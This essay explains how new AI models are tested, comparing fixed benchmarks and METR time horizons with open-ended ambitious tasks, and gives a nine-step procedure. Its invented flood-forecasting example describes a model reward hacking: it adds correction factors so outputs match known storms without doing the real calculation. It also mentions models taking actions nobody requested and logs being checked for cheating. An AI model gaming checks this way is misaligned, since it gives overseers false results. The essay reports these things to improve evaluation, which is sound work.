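# Testing New AI Models with the Most Ambitious Tasks Instead of Fixed Benchmarks

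## What is being measured when a new model is tested

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new models many times a year, and even the developers can't tell exactly what a new model can do from the training process alone, so people have to test it. Testers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which they run the same way on every model. Some people instead give the new model the hardest open-ended goal they have, ideally one that earlier models failed at, and see how far it gets.

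Both kinds of tester measure a model together with the setup it runs in. The model needs a prompt, which is the text that states the task. For longer work it also needs a scaffold, or harness, which is software that passes the model's requests to tools such as a web browser or a command line, returns the results, keeps a memory of the work so far and decides when to stop. A model that takes many steps on its own inside a scaffold is an agent, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an agent's score as a score for the model and harness together. The setup also includes the effort setting, which governs how much the model reasons before it answers, and the token budget, which caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it may read and write during the task. The computing resources available can also change the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in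 agentic coding evals*, one Claude model in one scaffold scored 6 percentage points higher on the same command-line tasks once the testers lifted the limits on those resources.

### One puzzle under different settings

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player moves the stack from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and just over a million for twenty.

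Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked models to write out every move. To vary the effort, they compared models that reason at length before answering with counterparts that do not. Across this puzzle and three others, the extra reasoning helped little or not at all on the smallest instances, but it did help on medium-sized ones. On the largest, accuracy fell to zero with or without it.

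The token budget in those runs was 64,000. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that each move takes about ten tokens to write, so the budget runs out at twelve or thirteen disks however well the model understands the puzzle. That cannot be the whole explanation, since most of the models collapsed before nine disks, and Lawsen suggests that they cut their lists short well before they had to. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, several of the models handled fifteen disks with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though in too few trials for firm statistics. Whether this is still the same task depends on what the tester wants to know. The program is the better answer for someone who needs the puzzle solved, but it doesn't show whether a model can carry out thousands of dull steps without a slip. A model with a tool that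 runs code could also execute its program and provide the full list.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) kept the same moves but changed the software around the model. That software splits the puzzle so that each call to the model produces a single move. It discards malformed replies and repeats the call until one answer leads every rival by k votes. If the model gets a move right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right move wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). When p = 0.99, a model working without votes makes its first error after about a hundred moves on average, whereas with k = 4 the wrong move wins roughly once in a hundred million moves. The system solved the puzzle with twenty disks without an error, and relatively small models were enough. However, the experimenters divided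 the puzzle into steps themselves, and in most real work that is a good part of the difficulty.

### Best, typical and ranking

People who ask whether a model "can do" something often conflate its best performance, its typical performance, and its rank against other models.

A model's capability frontier consists of the hardest tasks it can complete under favourable conditions. Finding it requires elicitation, which means every step testers take after training to bring out what the model can do. The British government's AI Security Institute lists prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, access to tools, agent scaffolds, and generating several answers to pick the best. Elicitation also includes using more computing effort and fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples.

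A model's typical score on a task can be 0% even when its best is 100%. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo tested six prompts, twenty times each. The bare question produced no correct answers, a template that made the model set out the situation and the task before answering produced 85%, and a fuller prompt with details about the user and the car produced 100%. Most people who simply typed in the question would therefore never have seen the model's best. Adding text to a prompt that works can also undo its benefit. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on Sonnet 4.6, the template alone scored 100 out of 100, but the same template inside two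 longer prompts of the sort that products use scored 0 and 6 out of 20.

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so what it can do at best may also differ from what it does reliably. Testers who care about the best result report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For an agent that succeeds three times in four, pass@3 is about 98%, but the chance that all three attempts succeed is only about 42%. Anthropic observes that the second figure matters more for an agent that deals with customers.

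Ranking models requires equal conditions, which rarely show every model at its best. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* therefore recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and the leading commercial products to find the frontier. This choice can change a score by more than the differences being studied. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites these figures and compares the 9.5-point gap with the 2 to 4 points that papers commonly present as a meaningful advance.

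Scaffolds often help some models more than others, which can change how the models rank. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and that the effect varied significantly between models. The effect on rankings depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports agreement between scaffolds of 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the lower figure has a wide margin of error. In the coding study *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), however, changing the scaffold hardly affected the accuracy of two recent models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and lowered that of a third, Inkling, by between 5.8 and 7.5 points in the worst case. The scaffold still affected cost, since Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task under one scaffold as under another.

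### GPQA and saturation

Benchmarks also lose their usefulness over time. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. Testers mostly use its "Diamond" subset, 198 multiple-choice questions that experts answered correctly but at most one in three non-experts did. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which energy difference would let a physicist tell the states apart.

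Each question in *GPQA Diamond* has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. In Vals AI's results, GPT-3.5 scored 30.56%, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o about 50%, and OpenAI's o1 73%. By 1 September 2026, the top score was 95.45%, three questions ahead of fifth place. Twenty-six models had passed 90%, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new releases.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with an index. It divides the gap between the first and fifth scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computes exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top scores bunch together. Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 came out at 0.7 or higher. Vals AI's top five scores on GPQA give about 0.97. The formula deliberately treats a test as much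 smaller than it is by using the square root of the number of questions. Counting all 198 GPQA questions would lower the result to 0.64, but the gap between first and fifth would still be well within what chance could produce. The index also measures only bunching, so it can be high on a benchmark where every model does badly, which the paper calls stagnation.

A saturated test still carries a little information. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how much, using a deliberately simple model that converts scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale built by the research group Epoch AI from many benchmarks. On one hard mathematics benchmark, a score of 50% places a model to within 0.75 points on that scale, while a score of 95% places it only to within 4 points.

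Even when GPQA was still a useful benchmark, each score reflected only one definition of success and one set of model settings. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each GPQA Diamond question 100 times. The model did tolerably when a bare majority of right answers counted as success, but under most prompts it hardly beat guessing when all 100 had to be right. In Vals AI's table, Grok 4 Fast scores 85% with reasoning and 62% without.

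### Uneven ability

GPT-5.2 scores 91.67% on GPQA in the same table. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) asked this model to multiply two whole numbers and reply with only the result. It was right on every pair up to 126 × 126, but it gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, and the correct answer is 10,414. It also answered incorrectly when asked whether the string 11000 contains an even number of ones.

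Part of the contrast comes from the settings. The model used more than 23,000 tokens per question in Vals AI's run, but in Sato's it had no room to work through the problem. A calculator would also help if the model called it. But even with reasoning switched on in the ordinary web interface, GPT-5.2 often judged an unbalanced string of eleven brackets to be balanced.

People judge a task's difficulty by how hard it is for people, but its difficulty for a model depends on the model's training text and the procedures it learned from that text. Sato's multiplication tests of Qwen2.5, a family of open models of different sizes, show how two models can fail at the same problem for unrelated reasons. The smallest model did better on products that appear more often in web text, which suggests it relied on memory. In the largest model, that link almost disappeared, and 90% of its errors were off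 by a multiple of ten, much like the mistakes people make when carrying.

The car-wash question produced an odd ranking for similar reasons. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times without any special prompt. According to daily.dev's summary, *Car wash test on 53 leading AI models*, only five were right every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, was among them, while GPT-5 was wrong three times in ten. People were wrong almost as often as GPT-5, with 71.5% of a control group of 10,000 correctly choosing to drive.

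Still, ability is not random. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) stresses that scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, even across subjects. The cause may be some general ability, or companies may work on every subject before each release. Either way, the correlation is between averages over many tasks. It suggests that a model with better science scores will probably also write better code, but gives little assurance that the model will succeed at a particular task that looks easier than the science. Such failures may be becoming rarer. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that they are harder to find, and predicts that models will catch many of their own during longer work.

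### Who needs the answer

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use such tests to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and that organisations use them to judge whether it can take over particular tasks. These users need different information. A developer deciding on release needs to know the best a model can do, because one of its many users may find the prompt that brings out a dangerous ability. A company that wants to automate refunds needs to know how the model typically performs, and a person choosing a subscription mostly wants to know how models rank. Governments have begun to take an interest in how the tests are done. NIST, the United States' standards agency, sought comments until the end of March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft guidance for benchmark tests of language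 models. Researchers at Princeton University responded with findings on how reliably agents perform, in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

All of them have little time before the next model comes out. Vals AI's GPQA table dates Google's Gemini 3 Flash to December 2025. By 1 September 2026, it also listed Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, four newer versions in about nine months.

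Testers hold three positions on how to spend that time. Some start with the most ambitious goal they have. The more careful among them run open-world evaluations, in which a model attempts one or a few long, realistic tasks with human help on incidental obstacles, and the testers read the logs closely. Defenders of fixed benchmarks want every model to face the same tasks and rules so that results can show a trend. One such trend is in the time horizon, the length of task a model should complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Supporters of systematic elicitation refine prompts and tools and increase computing effort until performance stops improving. They prefer a capability curve, which plots performance against token budget, to a single score. The three groups disagree about what a failed attempt proves, whether prompts and scaffolds from older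 models limit a new one, how much one successful project shows, and whether unsolved problems make good tests. They also disagree about how far any of these results carry over to research and ordinary work, and how much to trust a person's own first impressions.

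## The case for starting with the hardest task

People who start with the hardest task reason that a task the previous model already did well can't show what the new one adds. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) describes two days of work on a software library in November 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was using a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, which did most of the work on changes to 39 files. The preview expired before he finished, so he went back to the older Sonnet 4.5 and carried on at the same pace. The new model may well have been better, but two days of real programming didn't clearly show it.

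A hard task can reveal the difference between two models in far fewer attempts than an easy one. Suppose the old model completes an easy task 95% of the time and the new one 98%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a tester needs nearly 600 attempts per model to tell them apart. If the old model completes a harder task 5% of the time and the new one 60%, the tester needs only a dozen or so attempts per model. But nobody knows beforehand which hard tasks will show such a large improvement, and both models will fail at many of them.

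Anthropic gives its customers similar advice. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, its guide to a model it launched in June 2026, reports that the most successful teams gave the model the hardest problems they had not yet solved. The guide says that trying the model only on easier work "tends to undersell its capability range". It recommends picking a task harder than the user would have given an earlier model, then having Fable 5 work out the scope, ask questions and carry out the task. The guide adds that Fable 5 is also reliable on straightforward tasks, but that these are well below the limits of what it can do.

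Anthropic charges for this model by the token, so it earns more when customers bring it bigger jobs, and its marketing encourages them to do so. Anthropic's *Working with Autonomous Agents* (2026), a customer session held in June, offered to teach people to be more ambitious with open-ended problems. The product page for the current version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, presents it as a model for the hardest knowledge work and coding. The guide also gives no figures for the successful teams, who may have done well for other reasons. The advice could still be right, and Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, came to much the same view after failing to see a difference.

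Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, told an audience of founders that the skill now is to "give Claude a hard task that seems a little bit too hard" and let it verify its work along the way, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Boris Cherny on Trying to Get Claude Code to Rewrite the Claude App* (2026). His colleague Thariq Shihipar gave a reason to retry things in an interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*: "the last time I tried this, it was with the previous model". In the same interview, however, Cat Wu, also of the Claude Code team, said the team runs a whole set of fixed tests on each new model before swapping it in. Those tests have a different purpose, which is to check whether anything that used to work has got worse.

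Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Nate Schmidt, gives the most detailed account of someone testing this way. Schmidt evaluates models at Cursor, whose coding agent runs on models from all the major developers. One of his personal tests connects a model to a space-flight simulator with a one-line instruction to build a rocket and land it on the moon. Claude Opus spent twelve to sixteen hours on this without success. Its rockets ran out of fuel in orbit, and once it had added enough fuel, they were too heavy to leave the atmosphere.

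Schmidt later gave Fable 5 the same instruction. The first rocket reached low orbit and came back down, which looked like the old failure. But the transcript showed that the model had planned this flight to collect data for the next one. A few attempts later, its rocket landed on the moon, about two hours after the model started. Schmidt is still looking for the model's limits and next wants to leave it in charge of a back-end system for days or weeks.

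A simulator is a good test because the rocket either lands or doesn't. Still, the story covers one run per model, leaves out which version of Opus failed, and comes from the company that sells both models. Fable 5 had also set a new high of 72.9% on Cursor's own benchmark, so a fixed test had already shown the improvement. The moon landing added evidence of how the model went about its work, which a percentage can't show.

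### From GPT-4 to work that takes days

Researchers were testing models on unfamiliar tasks before agents could work for hours. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues tried GPT-4 on novel tasks instead of standard benchmarks. Novel tasks are useful because their answers are unlikely to be in the training text. But the person who invents a task usually also has to judge the result, and another researcher may judge it differently.

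Since then, the tasks have grown from ones a person could invent and judge in an afternoon to real research. *Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (2025) explains that some mathematicians began to test models as research assistants because many benchmark problems had become too easy, while most research questions were still too hard. In one trial it mentions, Feldman and Karbasi gave GPT-5-pro five open questions in combinatorial optimisation, and the model solved three. According to the paper, such trials take up experts' time, rest on subjective judgement and don't scale.

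A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) collected examples from several sciences, including proofs of open problems of a suitable size, and stated that none of this would have been possible twelve months earlier. Models have since solved much harder problems.

Evaluation runs have also become longer. According to *Transect* (2026), agents in current evaluations delegate to other agents and produce millions, sometimes billions, of tokens while working toward a goal. Runs this long are expensive, so evaluators can repeat them only a few times. This leaves the final score exposed to chance and makes the record of what the agent did much more important.

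### Open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "open-world evaluations" and gives the fullest defence of them. It contrasts studying a few messy, real-world runs closely with scoring many runs automatically.

Their argument starts from the difference between average and best performance. Measuring the average takes many attempts, but a few can show the best an agent can do if it has enough resources and some help with irrelevant obstacles. Even a few attempts can be expensive. An agent project at Anthropic to write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, cost about $20,000, and the group's own test, in which an agent published an iPhone app, cost about $1,000. Such runs are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so benchmark designers have to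 keep their tasks small and their budgets low, which hides what a model could do with more resources.

A small test also lets people help the agent. An agent that could do the whole job may get stuck on a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep programs out), a service's limit on requests, or a refusal on policy grounds. Benchmarks usually count this as a failure. Someone watching a single run can clear the obstacle and record that they did, which would be impractical across hundreds of tasks. Evaluators can also fix their setup after a trial run, whereas the makers of a published benchmark have to release a new version and either rerun the old models or give up the comparison over time.

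Kapoor and colleagues think benchmarks can also overstate models' abilities. A task specified precisely enough to score automatically is precise enough to train on, and some platforms that run benchmarks are also used for training. A high score may therefore reflect practice on very similar tasks.

Finally, what an agent can do today only with a large budget and favourable conditions may soon be common. Businesses and public bodies adopt AI more slowly than its abilities grow, so an early demonstration gives them more time to prepare. The group told Apple about the iPhone app four weeks before publishing so that the company could prepare for agents that submit apps in bulk. However, the forecast that such abilities may soon be common is based on how quickly costs have fallen and reliability has risen in the past, and a single run cannot measure either trend.

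Kapoor and colleagues place open-world evaluations at the far end of a five-level scale. Their essay for general readers, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, gives examples of each level and describes its weaknesses.

| Level | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions and answers | MMLU, GPQA | People rarely ask models multiple-choice questions |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench, Arena-Hard-Auto | Covers only short exchanges |
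| Agent benchmarks scored by outcome | SWE-bench, WebArena | Shows whether the agent finished, but not how |
| Agent benchmarks with log analysis | METR's time horizon tests | Still uses predefined tasks in an isolated environment |
| Open-world evaluations | The C compiler, the iPhone app | Hard to reproduce or to use for ranking models |

MMLU is a broad set of exam-style questions, SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software, and WebArena tests whether agents can carry out tasks on websites. METR is a research organisation that estimates the time horizons of new models.

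To decide whether a test belongs on the last level, the group looks at five dimensions:

1. Openness: whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms, or works in an isolated copy.
2. Complexity and duration: whether the task would take a person days or weeks, or only minutes or hours.
3. Number of tasks: whether there are few enough for someone to inspect each one closely.
4. Human intervention: whether people may help with incidental obstacles once the run has started.
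5. Method of evaluation: whether the result comes mainly from reading the logs or from one average score.

No single dimension determines whether a test counts as an open-world evaluation. Anthropic's experiment in which Claude played the video game Pokémon Red took place in an isolated environment, but Kapoor and colleagues count it because it was one very long task that people judged by watching how the model played. The grading method can also change how the same tasks are classified. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, comes close to an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work by hand, but resembles an ordinary agent benchmark when another model grades it. Some impressive uses of agents don't count as tests. Anthropic used agents to look for security flaws in the Firefox browser mainly to get the flaws fixed, and Kapoor and colleagues include such work only when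 someone has publicly documented what the agent did.

The group recommends testing models on very ambitious tasks as a complement to benchmarks, and acknowledges that this approach has limits. Two runs of the same agent may differ by more than two different agents do, so a handful of runs can't rank models reliably. Judging the work takes expertise, and when people have helped, it can be hard to tell how much the agent achieved alone.

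### The procedure

No single source sets out the whole method, but the guides and papers fit together into nine steps.

1. Set aside old notes on what models can't do. The notes describe an earlier model, and so do many of the prompts people wrote to work around its weaknesses. The failed tasks themselves are worth keeping.

2. Choose a goal that would take an expert days and that something other than the model can check, such as a test suite, a simulator or data the model hasn't seen. Cherny called verification "probably the single most important thing that people do not get right". Cherny's own example shows that a check can also miss the point. It asked Claude to rewrite its desktop app in another programming language and compare the two versions pixel by pixel, and the run was still going after two weeks. Daring Fireball objected that the app's main problem was its design, which a perfect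 copy would preserve. Testers should therefore write down in advance what counts as success and what it would show.

3. State the goal, its purpose, the limits and the check, but leave the steps to the model. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Shihipar warns that the model will follow very specific instructions even when it would do better to change course. With vague ones it falls back on common industry practice, which may not suit the job. Anthropic finds that Fable 5 tends to do better when it knows why someone wants the work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the guide to the next version, adds that this model needs little guidance on method for very long tasks if the goal is clear. The limits matter because Fable 5 occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email. The prompt should also state what help the agent may ask for. Kapoor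 and colleagues told theirs that it could hand over CAPTCHAs freely, since otherwise it might have avoided asking.

4. Allow high effort and long runs. In Claude Code, as Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains, the effort setting affects how many files the model reads, which tools it uses and how many steps it takes before it checks back, as well as how long it thinks. Fable 5.1's gains over Fable 5 were largest at the higher settings, so a low-effort test would have understated them. Anthropic also warns that the same setting can mean different amounts of thinking in different models, and recommends testing the levels again with each release. Both versions sometimes announce a next step and stop without taking it. A tester who doesn't reply "continue" may record a failure that never happened. A short trial run helps to catch faults in the setup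 before the expensive one begins.

5. Record every intervention, with the time, the reason and exactly what the person did. Accounts of one project show how easily this gets lost. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works at Anthropic. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports using a pre-release version of Fable 5 for much of the work of moving Bun to a new programming language. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner on about three hours of preparation with Claude before it wrote any code. But The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* credits the rewrite to a different model, Opus 5, and to a single line of instruction. Someone who read only that version would greatly underestimate the human share.

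6. Read the logs, after a success as well as a failure. Without the transcript, Schmidt's first rocket would have looked like a repeat of the old mistake. Schmidt's colleagues also read the logs of Fable 5's best benchmark results, because a score that high could have meant cheating. The logs should show which model did the work, too. Fable 5's safety filters block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, and many setups pass blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. A prompt that asks the model to write out its internal reasoning can set off the same switch, so a tester who wants fuller logs may end up testing the wrong model. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the logs, since they can run to hundreds of millions of tokens and one reading won't catch everything.

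7. After a failure, change one condition at a time, such as the effort level, a tool or a missing piece of information. If nothing helps, shrink the task until the model can do it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven leading models on 36 long research and development tasks and found that performance varied substantially from run to run. The scaffold affected how stable it was, and experience from earlier work sometimes helped and sometimes misled the agent. One better result after a change therefore proves little until the tester repeats it, and notes carried over from a failed run count as a change in themselves. Anthropic suggests that when a long task comes back wrong, the user probably needs to define it better or plan for surprises. That is often sensible, but a tester who always accepts it will never find a limit. At some point the record has to read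 that the model failed under these conditions.

8. After a success, enlarge the task. It can run for longer, involve messier material or allow less help. A model that succeeds straight away has shown only that its limit lies somewhere higher.

9. Keep the failures for the next release. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies how people use AI, recommends an "impossibility list" of things that AI definitely can't do yet but almost can. Willison (2024) quotes his example from that time, a satisfying puzzle or mystery for a person to solve. Willison has since let a similar collection run down, and in July 2026 admitted to finding it hard to think of tasks that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 couldn't do. The list should record the conditions of each failure along with the task. If the agent can search the web, the tester should also check whether someone has posted a solution in the meantime, because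 the new model may only have had to look it up.

### An invented example

In an invented example, an engineer at a river authority maintains a 1980s flood-forecasting program written in Fortran. She wants it rewritten in Python, which her colleagues know, and thinks this would take an expert two weeks. Last year's AI model produced code that ran but gave the wrong river levels. When a new model comes out, she tries again despite her note that AI can't do this.

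She has the old program's results for 40 past storms. She gives the model 30 of them and holds back ten, and will count the translation as a success if it matches every river level in those ten to within a centimetre. In her prompt, she explains that the only person who understands the old code is about to retire. She tells the model to leave the original files alone, stay away from the live forecasting system, and check its work against the 30 storms, but she doesn't say how to do the translation. She sets the effort to high and lets the model work overnight with no way to run the old program.

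In the first round she steps in twice. She approves a software download that the office network had blocked, and she tells the model that one group of rain gauges reports in inches. She logs the download as incidental but the tip about inches as real help, because an expert might have worked that out from the data. By morning the new program matches all 30 storms the model had seen but only six of the ten it hadn't. The logs show that the model couldn't reproduce the snowmelt calculation, so it added correction factors until the program's results matched the known storms. This is reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the task it was meant to verify.

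For the second round she changes one thing, letting the model run the old program on any input. She puts the remark about inches in the prompt so that the model has the same information as before, and starts it in an empty folder without its earlier notes. She runs the final check on a computer that doesn't have the old program, because otherwise a new version that just called the old one would pass. This time all ten storms match.

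That could still be luck, so she runs each setup twice more. Without access to the old program, the model fails both times. With access, it passes once and fails once, missing a single storm. She records that the model can do the job when it can run the original, and that it succeeded in two of three attempts. If the second round had failed as well, she would have tried the snowmelt calculation alone. Instead, she expands the task to include water released from dams, which the old program never covered and which will need a new check. She adds the translation without access to the original to her list for the next model.

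## The case for fixed benchmarks

The engineer at the river authority learned what one model could do with one program. She couldn't use her test to judge whether a rival model would have done better, or how much models had improved in a year, because she changed the conditions as she went and ran each version only three times. Defenders of fixed benchmarks care most about those two comparisons, and they accept smaller, tidier tasks to make them.

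Giving every model the same tasks is fair, and it also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose an older model solves 120 of 200 tasks and a newer one solves 132, a lead of 6 percentage points. If each model had its own random set of 200 tasks, the standard error of that lead (a measure of how far chance typically moves it) would be 4.8 points, so chance could easily explain the lead. Suppose instead that both models attempted the same 200 tasks, and the newer model solved 20 that the older one missed but missed 8 that the older one solved. Because neither model could have drawn an easier set, the standard error falls to 2.6 points, and chance would seldom produce a 6-point lead.

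A benchmark score also includes the failures. Suppose a company tries its new model on 20 ambitious projects and publishes only the best result. If the model succeeds at one such project in ten, the company has an 88% chance of at least one success to show. A model that succeeds half as often would still give it a 64% chance, so the success alone barely shows which model produced it. On a benchmark of several hundred such tasks, the models would score about 10% and 5%. Companies can still choose which benchmarks to mention in an announcement, so benchmarks protect best against selective reporting when outsiders such as METR or Vals AI run the tests.

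### Shared targets

In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho credits much of the success of machine learning to the "common task framework", an idea he takes from the linguist Mark Liberman. Competitors use the same public training data to predict the same thing, and a referee automatically scores their entries on data they haven't seen. Researchers can then quickly find out whether a new method beats the old ones, without arguing about how to judge it. The scores also reveal gains too small to see in a demonstration. In Liberman's account, progress usually came from many small improvements, and a gain of 1% could be a reason to celebrate.

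Donoho's argument is about developing methods, and it applies only partly to testing a finished model. A shared target speeds up progress because everyone works towards it, but for the same reason, scores on it can rise faster than the ability it was meant to measure.

Epoch AI defends benchmarks on the grounds that they help answer larger questions, and it lists nine. These include whether AI can do a whole job, whether the gap between leading and trailing models is the same in every subject, how much extra computing improves results, and whether models can learn during use. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests the last by having a model play a long, strategic board game repeatedly. Models play tolerably from the start, but so far they have improved little, if at all, with repetition. Whether they can improve matters for safety, because tests before release can't establish the limits of a model that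 keeps getting better in use. A single ambitious project would be a poor way to find out, since the evidence is how little a model's play changes from one game to the next.

Benchmarks can also show differences in models' strengths that a general impression would miss. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

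A lead of two or three points is harder to interpret. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the better model will usually get the higher score, but argues that the size of the gap has no fixed meaning. One more point could reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. If so, benchmarks can rank models but can't show whether progress is speeding up. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to replace the percentage with a more meaningful unit.

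### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring AI models by the time people need for the tasks the models can complete. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

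METR next tries the model on a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability, so even this fixed benchmark involves some elicitation. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set, with limits on tokens and time. Reviewers look for reward hacking and check that the token budget was large enough, since too small a budget would shorten the measured horizon. The whole process involves about a thousand runs and takes at least one to two weeks.

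METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the successes and failures. The curve gives the probability of success for a task of any length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success declines. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of b. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor.

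In a hypothetical example, METR has ten tasks at each of five lengths and runs an agent six times on each task, for 60 runs per length.

| Time a person needs | Successes in 60 runs | Observed rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50 | 83% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 36 | 60% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 24 | 40% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 10 | 17% | 20% |

The best fit has h = 1 hour and b = 1. The odds of success are four to one for a 15-minute task, two to one at 30 minutes and even at an hour, and they keep halving each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is therefore one hour. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is 15 minutes on this curve.

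People often misread these figures. A one-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, and the agent may finish in a fraction of that time or could in principle take longer. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance on every one-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks, always solved around a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project might need much less. A thousand one-hour problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

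An hour is easier to understand than a point on an index, but it isn't an even unit either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for models hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, while outside that range it rises roughly as METR assumed. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The essay's complaint about percentages also applies to hours, at least for the period when models' horizons were within that range.

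### Running out of long tasks

The time horizon has allowed comparisons across seven years of models, whatever its flaws as a unit. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) lists a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

By the end of that period, METR was short of hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The table below shows some of the new time horizons and a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

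| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

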